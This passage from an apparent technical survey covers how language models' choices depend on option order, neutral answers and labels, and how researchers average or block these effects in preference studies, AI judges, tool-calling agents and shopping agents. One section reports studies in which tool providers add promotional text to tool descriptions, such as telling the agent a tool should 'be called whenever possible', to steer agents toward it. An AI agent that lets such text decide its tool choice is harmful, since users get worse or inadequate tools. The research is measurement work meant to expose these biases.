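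In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested the effect of allowing neutral answers in 24 models. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. For *stated preferences*, they asked each model which of two values mattered more. For *revealed preferences*, they had the model choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas and recorded which values its choices favored. They computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. In some versions of the test, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

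| Where neutral answers were allowed | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Questions about values | Higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Questions about values and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

Both rankings left out neutral answers. Between 48 and 100 percent of each model's answers to the questions about values were neutral, so the ranking used only comparisons in which the model picked an option. These comparisons agreed better with the model's forced choices in the dilemmas. When the models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, many gave neutral answers so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The low correlation therefore does not show that the models act against their stated values.

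Leaving out every neutral answer also treats two different replies as the same. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70 percent of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends" when asked about values. A model that answers "Depends" may have a firm preference in every specific situation, such as privacy over truthfulness for medical records and truthfulness over privacy in court, so it would be a mistake to treat that answer as a 50–50 preference.

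Offering a neutral answer does not always change the result. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding "Prefer not to answer" rarely moved models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. When a model picked a side, it chose much as it had under forced choice. Researchers who follow the method of *Utility Engineering* may also get neutral replies when the prompt doesn't offer a neutral option. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each reply that names neither option as half a vote for each. A refusal therefore counts as a tie, just as always answering "A" does.

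Models can also misuse a neutral option. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave four models incomplete lists of someone's preferences and asked questions that the lists did not always answer. When the choices included "there is not enough information to decide", Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at spotting unanswerable questions about pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began choosing that answer for questions that had an answer in the lists. In Ren and colleagues' tests, an option for indifference either left the unwanted shifts large or, in OLMo-2-32B, also removed most of the effect that the user's attitude to risk should have had on risky choices. An "equal" option alone did not reliably reduce order disagreement in AI judges either. In both settings, researchers need to test neutral options on questions where they know whether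 the neutral answer is correct.

### Several rankings in one model

A model's answers might also come from more than one ranking. Suppose it recommends a holiday by price a third of the time, by weather a third of the time and by quiet a third of the time:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Beach | City | Mountains |
| Weather | City | Mountains | Beach |
| Quiet | Mountains | Beach | City |

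The beach ranks above the city in two of the three rankings, the city above the mountains in two, and the mountains above the beach in two. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle in which the winner of each pair gets 67 percent of the choices. The best single set of utilities would rate all three holidays equally and predict a 50-50 split for each pair.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that this happens in real models. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities is larger and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

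The researchers looked for choices that a single ranking with random noise cannot explain. If the noise is equally large for every item, a model that chooses x over y 70 percent of the time and y over z 60 percent of the time must choose x over z at least 70 percent of the time. If it chooses x over z only 50 percent of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this shortfall over many triples of items and compared the average with that of choices simulated from a single noisy ranking.

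The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. They remained larger within a single wording and order, so mixing different orders cannot fully explain the excess. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some choices also formed cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

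The labels may still have contributed. In the published pseudocode, the program draws two letters for each pair and uses them in all of that pair's prompts. If the experiment ran that way, a model biased toward the letter B would favor whichever item was labeled B, in both orders and under every wording. Because different pairs have different letters, this bias could lead the model to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Chawla and colleagues checked the effects of wording and order but did not repeat the analysis with fixed letters.

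A shortfall is also consistent with the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. If x, y and z have average values of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 15.5 for x and 0.5 for each of the others, the model predicts that x beats y 60 percent of the time, y beats z 84 percent of the time and x beats z only 69 percent of the time. If the noise were equal, x would have to beat z at least 84 percent of the time. Cycles are stronger evidence, because in both models the outcome with the higher average value must win more than half the time.

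To describe several rankings, Chawla and colleagues use a *mixture* of Bradley-Terry models:

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))].

For each answer, the model uses ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ, it then picks either option with equal probability, and otherwise it chooses according to that ranking's scores θₖ. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives.

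A model whose choices fit several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit needed only one ranking. In one of these, Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the choices were still more inconsistent than a single noisy ranking allows, so something other than a mixture of rankings must be involved. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across items.

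The kind of question also affects how consistent a model's choices are. Buchanan and Foster found that models gave almost perfectly consistent rankings when they compared investments described by two numbers each. The people in a car dilemma differ in age, occupation and other respects, so there are more criteria a model could use to choose between them.

If a model switches between rankings, averaging its answers into one utility can hide what users experience. Suppose it ranks outcomes one way in half of its answers and the opposite way in the other half. Every pair then averages to 50 percent, just as it would if the model answered at random or always chose the option labeled A, but each user gets advice based on a definite ranking. The utility still describes how often the model makes each choice, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent between the outcomes.

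### When an earlier answer becomes context

One way to look for separate rankings is to ask a model several questions in the same conversation and check whether its answers all follow one ranking. But changing the order of the questions changes what the model has already said when it answers each one, which may be relevant, whereas swapping two options leaves the question and everything before it the same. For example, a travel assistant that has just chosen an overnight train should take that into account when it is next asked about hotels, because the traveler will spend that night on the train.

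People are sensitive to question order even when the questions are only loosely connected. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy:

| | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The ratings alone do not show how the first answer affected the second. They are close to what the poll would have found if 40 percent of people repeated their first answer and the rest answered independently. Clinton's rating in second place would then be 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50 = 57.2 percent, and Gore's would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68 = 60.8 percent. But 30 percent of people would also have given the two men different ratings, and only about 22 percent did, in either order.

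Kang tried to measure the effects of question order in a small model, Qwen3-4B, by leaving its first answer in the conversation and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1. Changing which label stood for "yes" also changed several results. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how question order affects the model, but it shows that researchers need to balance the labels even when they are studying question order.

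An earlier answer clearly influences newer and larger models when they are asked the same question again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then asked the question again. They chose verdicts that the model gave in only a minority of fresh conversations. On average, frontier models then gave their usual answer only 53 percent as often as in fresh conversations, and 37 to 40 percent as often when the inserted verdict came with reasons.

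Ten answers in one conversation are therefore not ten independent samples. A model with no preference between the car and the money might pick the car once and then stick to it, which would look like the firm preference in the first row of the table of response patterns. To measure how often a model would choose each outcome, researchers must start a new conversation for every sample.

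## What averaging over orderings removes, and what it costs

To get past GPT-4o's habit of answering "A", Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers. This remedy, *order averaging*, works for any menu:

1. List the options in a new order, with the letters still running alphabetically from the top.
2. Ask the model in a new conversation and record the probability of each letter. If the model returns only text, ask several times and use the share of replies for each letter.
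3. Replace each letter with the content it stood for in that list.
4. Repeat this for the other orderings and average the probabilities of each content.
5. Choose the content with the highest average, or report a tie.

Suppose a travel assistant answers "A" with probability 0.8 when A is the train and B is the coach, and with probability 0.6 when the two are swapped. The train gets 0.8 in the first order and 0.4 in the second, so its average is 0.6.

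### Why the average is invariant

Let P(c | π) be the probability that the model picks content c when the options appear in order π. With n options there are n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the average is

Q(c) = (1/n!) Σ P(c | π), summed over all orderings π.

Suppose the procedure starts from a different ordering of the same menu. It still sends each of the n! orderings to the model once. The sum has the same terms in a different sequence, so Q(c) stays the same. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds however biased the model is.

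Two methods that need fewer calls are also invariant. In one, the developer shuffles the options once at random and accepts the answer. This takes a single call, and the probability of ending up with content c is exactly Q(c). That may be enough over thousands of questions, but any one answer still depends on the random order, and the extra calls in order averaging reduce that dependence.

The other method is to sort the options alphabetically by their text, so that every version of a menu produces the same prompt. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five sets of questions with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, after training them on similar questions. Sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2 percent of one model's answers and 8.5 percent of the other's. Sorting makes the choice invariant but doesn't remove the position bias, which now favors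 options according to how their text begins. Averaging treats the options more evenly because each one appears in every position.

### Twenty-four orderings or four rotations

The number of calls grows quickly, so developers often use only the *cyclic rotations*, the orderings you get by repeatedly moving the top option to the bottom.

| Options | All orderings | Rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
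| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 |

With a ferry added to the travel menu, the four rotations are:

- train, coach, flight, ferry
- coach, flight, ferry, train
- flight, ferry, train, coach
- ferry, train, coach, flight

Each option appears in each position once, so a bonus that depends only on position benefits all four equally. But the rotations don't balance which options are next to each other. The coach comes directly after the train in three of the four lists and never directly before it, while the train and the flight are never next to each other. If a 25-euro coach looks especially cheap right after a 60-euro train, averaging over the rotations keeps most of that advantage.

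The 24 orderings of four options fall into six groups of four rotations, and each group can give a different average. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) point out in *Set-LLM* that the answer from a vote over rotations can therefore depend on the starting order. In Teng and colleagues' tests, one shuffle changed 7.1 percent of Gemma's answers and 7.4 percent of Qwen's. Averaging over rotations lowered these figures to 2.3 and 3.0 percent.

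Labels need to be permuted separately whenever they can move independently of position. The procedure above keeps A on the top line, so averaging cancels label bias and position bias together. But if each option keeps its own label as it moves, averaging over positions doesn't remove label bias. Cohere's Command model favored the label RV wherever it appeared, so averaging over positions would still give RV 98 percent. With four options, combining four rotations of the contents with four rotations of the letters takes 16 prompts and pairs every content with every combination of letter and position. Using all permutations of both would take 24 × 24 = 576 prompts.

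Teng and colleagues also measured the effects of letters and positions separately, before any training. Moving only the letters changed 9.1 percent of Gemma's answers and 14.0 percent of Qwen's. Moving the options with their letters attached changed 12.0 and 22.7 percent. Position therefore mattered more in both models, but Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that letters mattered more, so it isn't safe to permute only one of them.

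### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose a judge compares summaries x and y. The *log-odds* of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p = 0.5. On this scale, let Δ = 0.5 be the judge's preference for x over y, and let b = 2 be the bonus it gives whichever summary comes first.

| | Log-odds for x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| x first | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.924 |
| y first | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 0.182 |
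| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.553 |
| No position bias | 0.5 | 0.622 |

The average probability favors the right summary but understates the preference. Averaging the log-odds recovers Δ exactly, because the bonus is added in one ordering and subtracted in the other. Half the difference between the two log-odds, (2.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2, gives the bias.

*DIAL* proves in general that if the bias is additive on the log-odds scale, the average probability lies on the same side of one half as the unbiased value, but closer to one half. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that averaging over rotations made the probabilities on multiple-choice questions noticeably flatter. Someone who acts only on answers above 90 percent confidence will therefore act less often after averaging.

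The shrinkage is also uneven. With b = 2, averaging the probabilities reduces a true lead of 1 to 0.45 and a true lead of 2 to 1.05. If x leads y by 1 and y leads z by 1, the averaged leads are 0.45 for x over y, 0.45 for y over z, and 1.05 for x over z. No single set of scores fits all three, because the first two leads add up to 0.90. A researcher who fits utilities to averaged choices therefore fits a slightly wrong model, although *DIAL* notes that the error can be small in practice.

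If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, its estimated log-odds are infinite. This method therefore works best with a model that reports probabilities, but many commercial models return only text.

The bias may not be additive in this simple way. One summary may gain more from first place than the other does, for instance because the model reads the second summary with the first one in view. Let the bonus be 1 when x comes first and 3 when y does. The log-odds for x are then 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. Their average is −0.5, and the average probability is 0.447. The judge now appears to prefer y on either scale. In general, averaging the log-odds gives

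Δ + (bonus for x in first place − bonus for y in first place) / 2.

The answer is still invariant, since it uses both orders, but it is wrong about Δ. You can't detect this error from the two answers alone, because any two log-odds fit some additive Δ and b perfectly. A third summary allows a partial check. If x leads y by 0.5 and y leads z by 0.5, then x should lead z by 1. A mismatch means the bias is not additive or the judge's preferences do not fit one scale.

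### No preference, no winner

If a judge always picks the first summary, every pair averages to a tie, and further calls will not change that. When DeepSeek-V3.1 sees the article above the summaries, averaging its verdicts produces ties on 638 of the 1,200 Guardian pairs. The editor, who has to rank the summarizers, therefore gets no preference on more than half the pairs. These ties may or may not mean that the model is indifferent.

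Averaging verdicts over two orders does not raise accuracy on average if a coin toss settles the ties. It affects only the pairs where the two orders give different verdicts, and a coin toss gets half of those right, as does a single order chosen at random. Egressy and Stühmer's figures support this. Before fine-tuning, the small model Gemma 2B averaged 57.5 percent over the two orders on two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, and a vote over both orders scored 56.0 percent. After fine-tuning, both figures were 84.1 percent.

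With more than two options, a vote across orderings can improve accuracy, because an answer the model picks in most orderings wins even if it picks others in the rest. On four-option science questions, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 56.3 percent over all 24 orderings, while a vote over them scored 59.6 percent. Averaging probabilities can help even with two options if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In both cases, the model already tended to favor the right answer, but the order of the options sometimes changed its choice.

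### Shuffling the scores in a grading rubric

Order can matter even when a judge grades a single text. Many judges receive a rubric that describes what earns each score from 1 to 5 and choose one of the five descriptions, which makes grading a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, February 2026) tested six open-weight judges on chat answers, stories and news summaries. It used ten orderings of the scores: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appeared twice in each place, so a judge without position bias would pick every place 20 percent of the time.

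The researchers compared three ways of using ten calls per text: the ten balanced orderings, ten random orderings, and the usual order ten times. For the two collections with human ratings, they correlated those ratings with each judge's average scores. The table shows the results for news summaries.

| Judge | Picked the first place | Picked the last place | Gain in correlation, balanced over usual order |
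|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 |

Across both collections, the balanced orderings did detectably better in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and collection and never detectably worse. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones. Three orderings gave 70 percent of the gain and five gave 87 percent, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8 percent.

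The study concludes that shuffling brings judges' scores closer to people's mainly when the judges are strongly biased. The table supports this only loosely, because Gemma-3-27B has by far the strongest bias but gained less than Qwen3.5-9B. Another explanation is that averaging gives finer scores. The judges ran at temperature 0, so ten runs in the same order nearly always return the same whole number, while ten different orders might average 3.4. Two stories that both scored 3 can then get different scores. When the researchers instead raised the temperature for Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation with people on the stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position bias did not fall. Some of the gain from shuffling may also come from finer scores.

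In the study, moving from the usual order to the balanced ones changed which of four candidate texts ranked first on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Finer scores could also account for part of this effect, because some of the changes may only have broken ties between equal whole-number scores.

Ten calls per text are hard to justify when three get most of the benefit, and even ten leave another order effect in place. If a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, the order of these criteria also affects the scores. This effect was detectable in 58 of 60 tests and moved one average score by 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Removing it takes a second set of permutations. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores left their position bias at 99 percent of its original strength, so better instructions are not a substitute for averaging.

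### Estimating the bias and removing it

If the bias is the same on every question, a developer can measure it on a few questions and subtract it from the scores on the rest. PriDe, a method Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this for answer letters. It treats letter preference as a factor that multiplies the probability the model assigns to an option's content. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the letter preference becomes the additive bias in the worked example.

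PriDe runs all the rotations on a small sample of questions and averages the log-probability of each letter. Each answer appears once beside each letter, so the answers add the same amount to every average, and the differences between the averages come from the letters alone. On the other questions, PriDe queries the model once and divides the letter preference out of its probabilities. With four options and a 5 percent sample, this takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 calls per question instead of 4.

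The estimates transferred fairly well between subjects, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The larger problem is that this kind of correction assumes one fixed preference, which may be why it barely reduced the flips in Ok and colleagues' tests.

*DIAL*, from September 2026, estimates a separate bonus for each judge when several judges compare answers from the same set of AI models. For judge k and models i and j,

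log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + bₖ if i's answer comes first, and sᵢ − sⱼ − bₖ if it comes second.

Here sᵢ is judge k's score for model i, and bₖ is its bonus for first place. It may seem that estimating bₖ requires both orders of at least one pair, but a triangle of models is enough. Let the judge compare x with y, y with z, and x with z, with the model named first always in first place. The log-odds are

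- L₁ = s(x) − s(y) + b
- L₂ = s(y) − s(z) + b
- L₃ = s(x) − s(z) + b.

Then L₁ + L₂ − L₃ = b, because the scores cancel. Three prompts are enough where order averaging would need six. The method fails if every comparison puts an old model first and a new model second, because a bonus for being listed first then can't be distinguished from the old models being better.

*DIAL* collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, in both orders, on three sets of answers that people had also compared. It then simulated carelessly collected data by swapping the order in only 5 percent of comparisons and adding eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. *DIAL* still predicted held-out human votes about as well as before. The same method without the position term got worse, as did a simpler fit that ignored both the order and the judge's identity. *DIAL* is therefore most useful for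 data already collected without balancing the order, though it does not model ties.

Position bias is unusually easy to estimate because the same answer can appear first or second, whereas a summary has only one length. Suppose a judge adds a bonus for long summaries. Raising the estimated bonus by one point and lowering the estimated quality of every long summary by one point leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that no number of comparisons can separate the bonus from quality, and in their data 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Their remedy, modeled on the swap test, is to present the same content at two lengths.

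### Models that cannot see the order

Another approach removes the order before the model can use it. Unlike averaging, this also works when the output is free text. If a doctor asks for one summary of ten medical papers, there is no obvious way to average the summaries from different orderings of the papers.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which changes two parts of a transformer. All options start from the same position number, and no token in one option can draw information from another option. The words inside each option keep their order, and the text after the options can draw on all of them. Since attention by itself ignores order, the output cannot depend on the order of the options. The method needs no training and takes one model call. The guarantee does not hold if the prompt numbers the options,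 because the numbers reveal their order.

Ordinary models have never seen input in the set format that Set-Based Prompting uses. On MMLU questions, Llama 2 models using this method scored within or above the middle half of their results across the 24 ordinary orderings, but Llama 3 scored only as well as in its worst ordering. In Teng and colleagues' 2026 tests, Gemma 4 12B scored 48.1 percent with Set-Based Prompting, and Qwen3-8B scored 50.9 percent. The same models scored 80.4 and 77.9 percent when answering by letter, though only after training on similar questions. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports that training a model on prompts in the set format significantly improves its accuracy with Set-Based Prompting.

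Wang and colleagues' position-invariant attention method, PINE, also works without training, but it lets the model use the other options when it processes each one. It raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points when models judged pairs of reasoning answers, but it needs extra computation to rank the options by importance. Teng and colleagues note that accuracy in such designs can still vary with the order of the options.

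Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM resembles Set-Based Prompting but also lets the model use the options when processing the question. It requires fine-tuning. On the four-option science questions, Gemma 2B with Set-LLM scored 65.0 percent in one call, compared with 59.6 percent for the vote over 24 orderings. Across five models and four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat the vote in 16 of 20 comparisons. Invariance also depended on running the model at 32-bit precision, because computers round sums slightly differently when the terms are added in a different order.

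Set-LLM did worse in Teng and colleagues' tests, where it scored 75.5 percent on Gemma and 72.1 percent on Qwen. The gap was widest on a set of questions unlike the training data, which suggests that changing the attention makes the model lose some of what it had learned. Teng and colleagues had to rebuild Set-LLM because its code was not public.

Their own design, Prism-1, goes further and reads each option as if it were the only one, much as a scalar reward model does, so shuffling the options cannot change its choice. It scores how likely the model is to answer "yes" when asked whether the option is correct, then turns the scores into probabilities. Prism-1 scored 79.5 percent on Gemma and 78.0 on Qwen, close to the trained models that answered by letter. When an answer counted only if it was right in both the original and a shuffled order, Prism-1 led those models by 1.6 points on Gemma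 and 3.7 on Qwen.

Isolating the options also stops one option from influencing the choice among the others. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text named a wrong answer as the correct one. Set-Based Prompting then switched to that wrong answer on 55 percent of questions with one model and 31 percent with the other, even though option order cannot affect its answers, while Prism-1 never switched. However, Prism-1 cannot compare options, so it is poorly suited to questions such as "Which is the odd one out?".

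### When the order carries information

All of these methods assume that the order of the options has no meaning. The simplest exception is an option that reads "none of the above". If it moves from fourth place to second, it refers to one option instead of three, so it may become true. Keeping it last and permuting the other three takes six orderings instead of 24, but any bias toward the last place still affects it. Rewording it as "none of the other options" keeps its meaning fixed, so it can move with the rest. Even the reworded version is a problem for Prism-1, which has no access to the other options.

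Order also matters when a prompt lists steps to be done in sequence. A first-aid prompt may list "call an ambulance", "start chest compressions" and "attach the defibrillator" in the order someone should do them, and shuffling the steps loses that order. If the model is choosing between two complete plans, the plans can swap places while the steps inside each plan stay in order. PINE similarly ignores the order of documents but preserves the order of words within each one.

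A list ranked by relevance is harder to handle, because the rank is evidence and position bias can look like good use of it. Suppose a search engine returns three pages with equally convincing descriptions, and we know from experience that the first is right 60 percent of the time, the second 25 percent and the third 15 percent. An assistant that picks the first page is right 60 percent of the time, but after averaging over all orderings, the three pages tie and a random pick is right only a third of the time.

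Before shuffling, the developer can keep this evidence by writing it into each option, for example as "ranked first by the search engine". The rank is then part of the option's content, and averaging removes only the effect of the option's position in the prompt. This works only if the developer knows that the order was informative. A list from another program often comes with no indication of whether the program sorted it by relevance, by date or not at all.

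## An agent choosing among tools that do the same job

An AI agent does much of its work by calling *tools*, programs that send an email, look up the weather or place an order. The agent receives a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and a set of input fields. Many applications build this list through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools from independent providers. Several providers may offer the same service, so the list can contain tools that would do a job equally well.

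In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest case by taking requests that each need one tool and adding a second tool with the same description and input fields. The table shows how often two models called each tool with correct inputs.

| Tool called correctly | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Second | 13.6% | 0.0% |
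| At least one of them | 81.0% | 76.7% |

GPT-4.1's first two figures, 80.2 and 13.6 percent, add up to more than 81.0 percent because it sometimes called both tools. It used both correctly in 12.8 percent of cases (80.2 + 13.6 − 81.0) and only the second in 0.8 percent. The tools' names ended in 1 and 2, so some of the preference for the first tool may be due to its number instead of its position.

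Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, used random two-letter endings instead. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning off or at a minimum. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in 92 to 100 percent of trials.

The direction of the bias can depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always picked the first tool in some of these comparisons, but in *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) it picked the first of two neutral listings only 21 percent of the time.

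A difference between tools that matters for the request can override their order. When Li and colleagues asked for an email with a CC recipient and only one tool had a CC field, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. Renaming a tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut its share of choices to between 1 and 10 percent, while renaming it "receiver" left its share at 35 to 51 percent. Avoiding "recipient_id" is sensible, since the name suggests an account number instead of an email address. But when the only tool with a CC field also had the "recipient_id" field, three models chose it in just 53 to 67 percent of trials and otherwise picked a tool that could not send the copy.

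### Descriptions that advertise

Providers write the descriptions of their own tools, so they can use them to advertise. Faghih and colleagues added promotional text to one of two otherwise identical tools, tested the pair in both orders, and compared how often the models used each tool correctly.

| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective function, to "be called whenever possible" | 7.5 times the use | 7.8 times |
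| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Over 100,000 users worldwide | 1.3 times | 1.0 times |
| Several additions combined | 12.2 times | 11.2 times |

Reasoning did not prevent this. When the researchers tested different edits against each other, the reasoning model o4-mini reacted most strongly to the claim that a tool was the most effective. It used tools with that claim 17 times as often as competing tools.

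Praise can also lead an agent to choose a tool that cannot do the job. In one of Wang's tests, the request involved a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted up to 2 GB. Across four tasks with numerical limits, GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool in 16 percent of trials when neither description contained praise, and in 51 percent when the inadequate tool's description contained four kinds of praise. It never made this mistake when the tool was inadequate because it did not cover a region or language. Listing the limits in separate fields and leaving out the sales text raised the model's correct choices from 49 to 88 percent.

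### Ten groups of interchangeable tools

Real tools that do the same job have different names and descriptions, so an agent can favor a particular tool as well as a position in the list. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues measured both tendencies in *BiasBusters*, first posted in October 2025. They used a program to group services with similar descriptions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. GPT-4 then flagged any service that could not do the same task as the rest of its group, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. This produced ten groups of five services, for tasks such as weather forecasting and identifying the language of a text.

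For each group, GPT-4 then wrote 100 requests that all five services could answer, and the researchers removed any that favored one provider. Each model received every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service appeared once in each position. Each model therefore made 500 choices per group, and the researchers ran the whole test three times.

They measured *tool bias* as the total variation distance between the services' shares of calls and an even split, and *position bias* as the same distance for the five positions. With five options, each measure ranges from 0 to 0.8. An agent that always calls the same service has a tool bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0. An agent that always calls whichever service is listed first has the reverse.

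| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Averaging the measures makes the bias look milder than it is. Blankenstein and colleagues interpret an average of 0.3 to 0.4 as meaning that 30 to 40 percent of choices would have to move to make the split even, but this is correct only for each measure separately. An agent that always calls the same service averages 0.4, as does an agent that always calls the first service listed. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek, at 0.377, therefore score close to an agent with a completely fixed habit.

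Tool bias was usually high where position bias was low, and vice versa. When no service in a group was a clear favorite, the models relied more on position, much as AI judges do when two answers are close in quality. Five of the seven models also tended to favor the same services, so using several different models would not necessarily even out the traffic. In the group for converting addresses into coordinates, some services received ten times as many calls as others.

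### Where the preferences come from

To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers replaced parts of the listings with random text and measured how far the services' shares moved, again as a total variation distance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling all descriptions and input fields moved the shares by 0.450. Scrambling only the most popular service's description moved them by 0.419, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved them by 0.338. The swap reversed the two services' popularity in one group but hardly affected it in another. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects.

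Gemini's choices were less even with meaningless descriptions, as its tool bias rose from 0.365 with the original listings to about 0.42. The model evidently chose based on whatever text remained, or on patterns in the random text.

The researchers also tried to predict each service's share from seven features, including its age, the length of its description and how closely the description matched the requests. The match with the requests was the best predictor, but its correlation with share was only 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. All seven features together explained 14 percent of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini, which is no better than chance, because seven meaningless features fitted to the same 50 services would be expected to explain 7/49, or about 14 percent.

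Training on text about a service can also make a model choose it more often, without making it the dominant choice. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service, and the service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent. That was still below the 20 percent it would get if the model chose every service equally often.

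### Filtering first, then drawing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy with three steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and lists the tools that can handle it.
2. An ordinary program picks one of those tools at random, with equal probability.
3. The main model receives only that tool and calls it.

The order of the original list can then affect the choice only through the filter. On 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, the filter kept 88.6 percent of the suitable tools, and 99.6 percent of the tools it kept were suitable. For GPT-4.1 mini, the remedy reduced tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.04 over 500 uniformly random draws. One weather service still received too few calls, perhaps because the model had trouble using it correctly.

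The filter's omissions matter more than its high precision suggests. When only two of the eight tools were suitable, it kept 77 percent of the suitable ones. If the omissions are random, every provider loses about equally. But if the filter regularly leaves out the same provider, the random draw can't correct for that, because it only includes tools the filter kept.

The draw also ignores differences among suitable tools. If one weather service charges twice as much as another for the same forecast, the program should compare prices first and draw only among tools that are still tied.

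### Shopping agents and the order of listings

Products in a shop are seldom equally good, so a good position can help sell a worse product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied this with a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page with the products in random positions. They also varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges such as "Sponsored". Because placement was random, better products did not get better positions on average.

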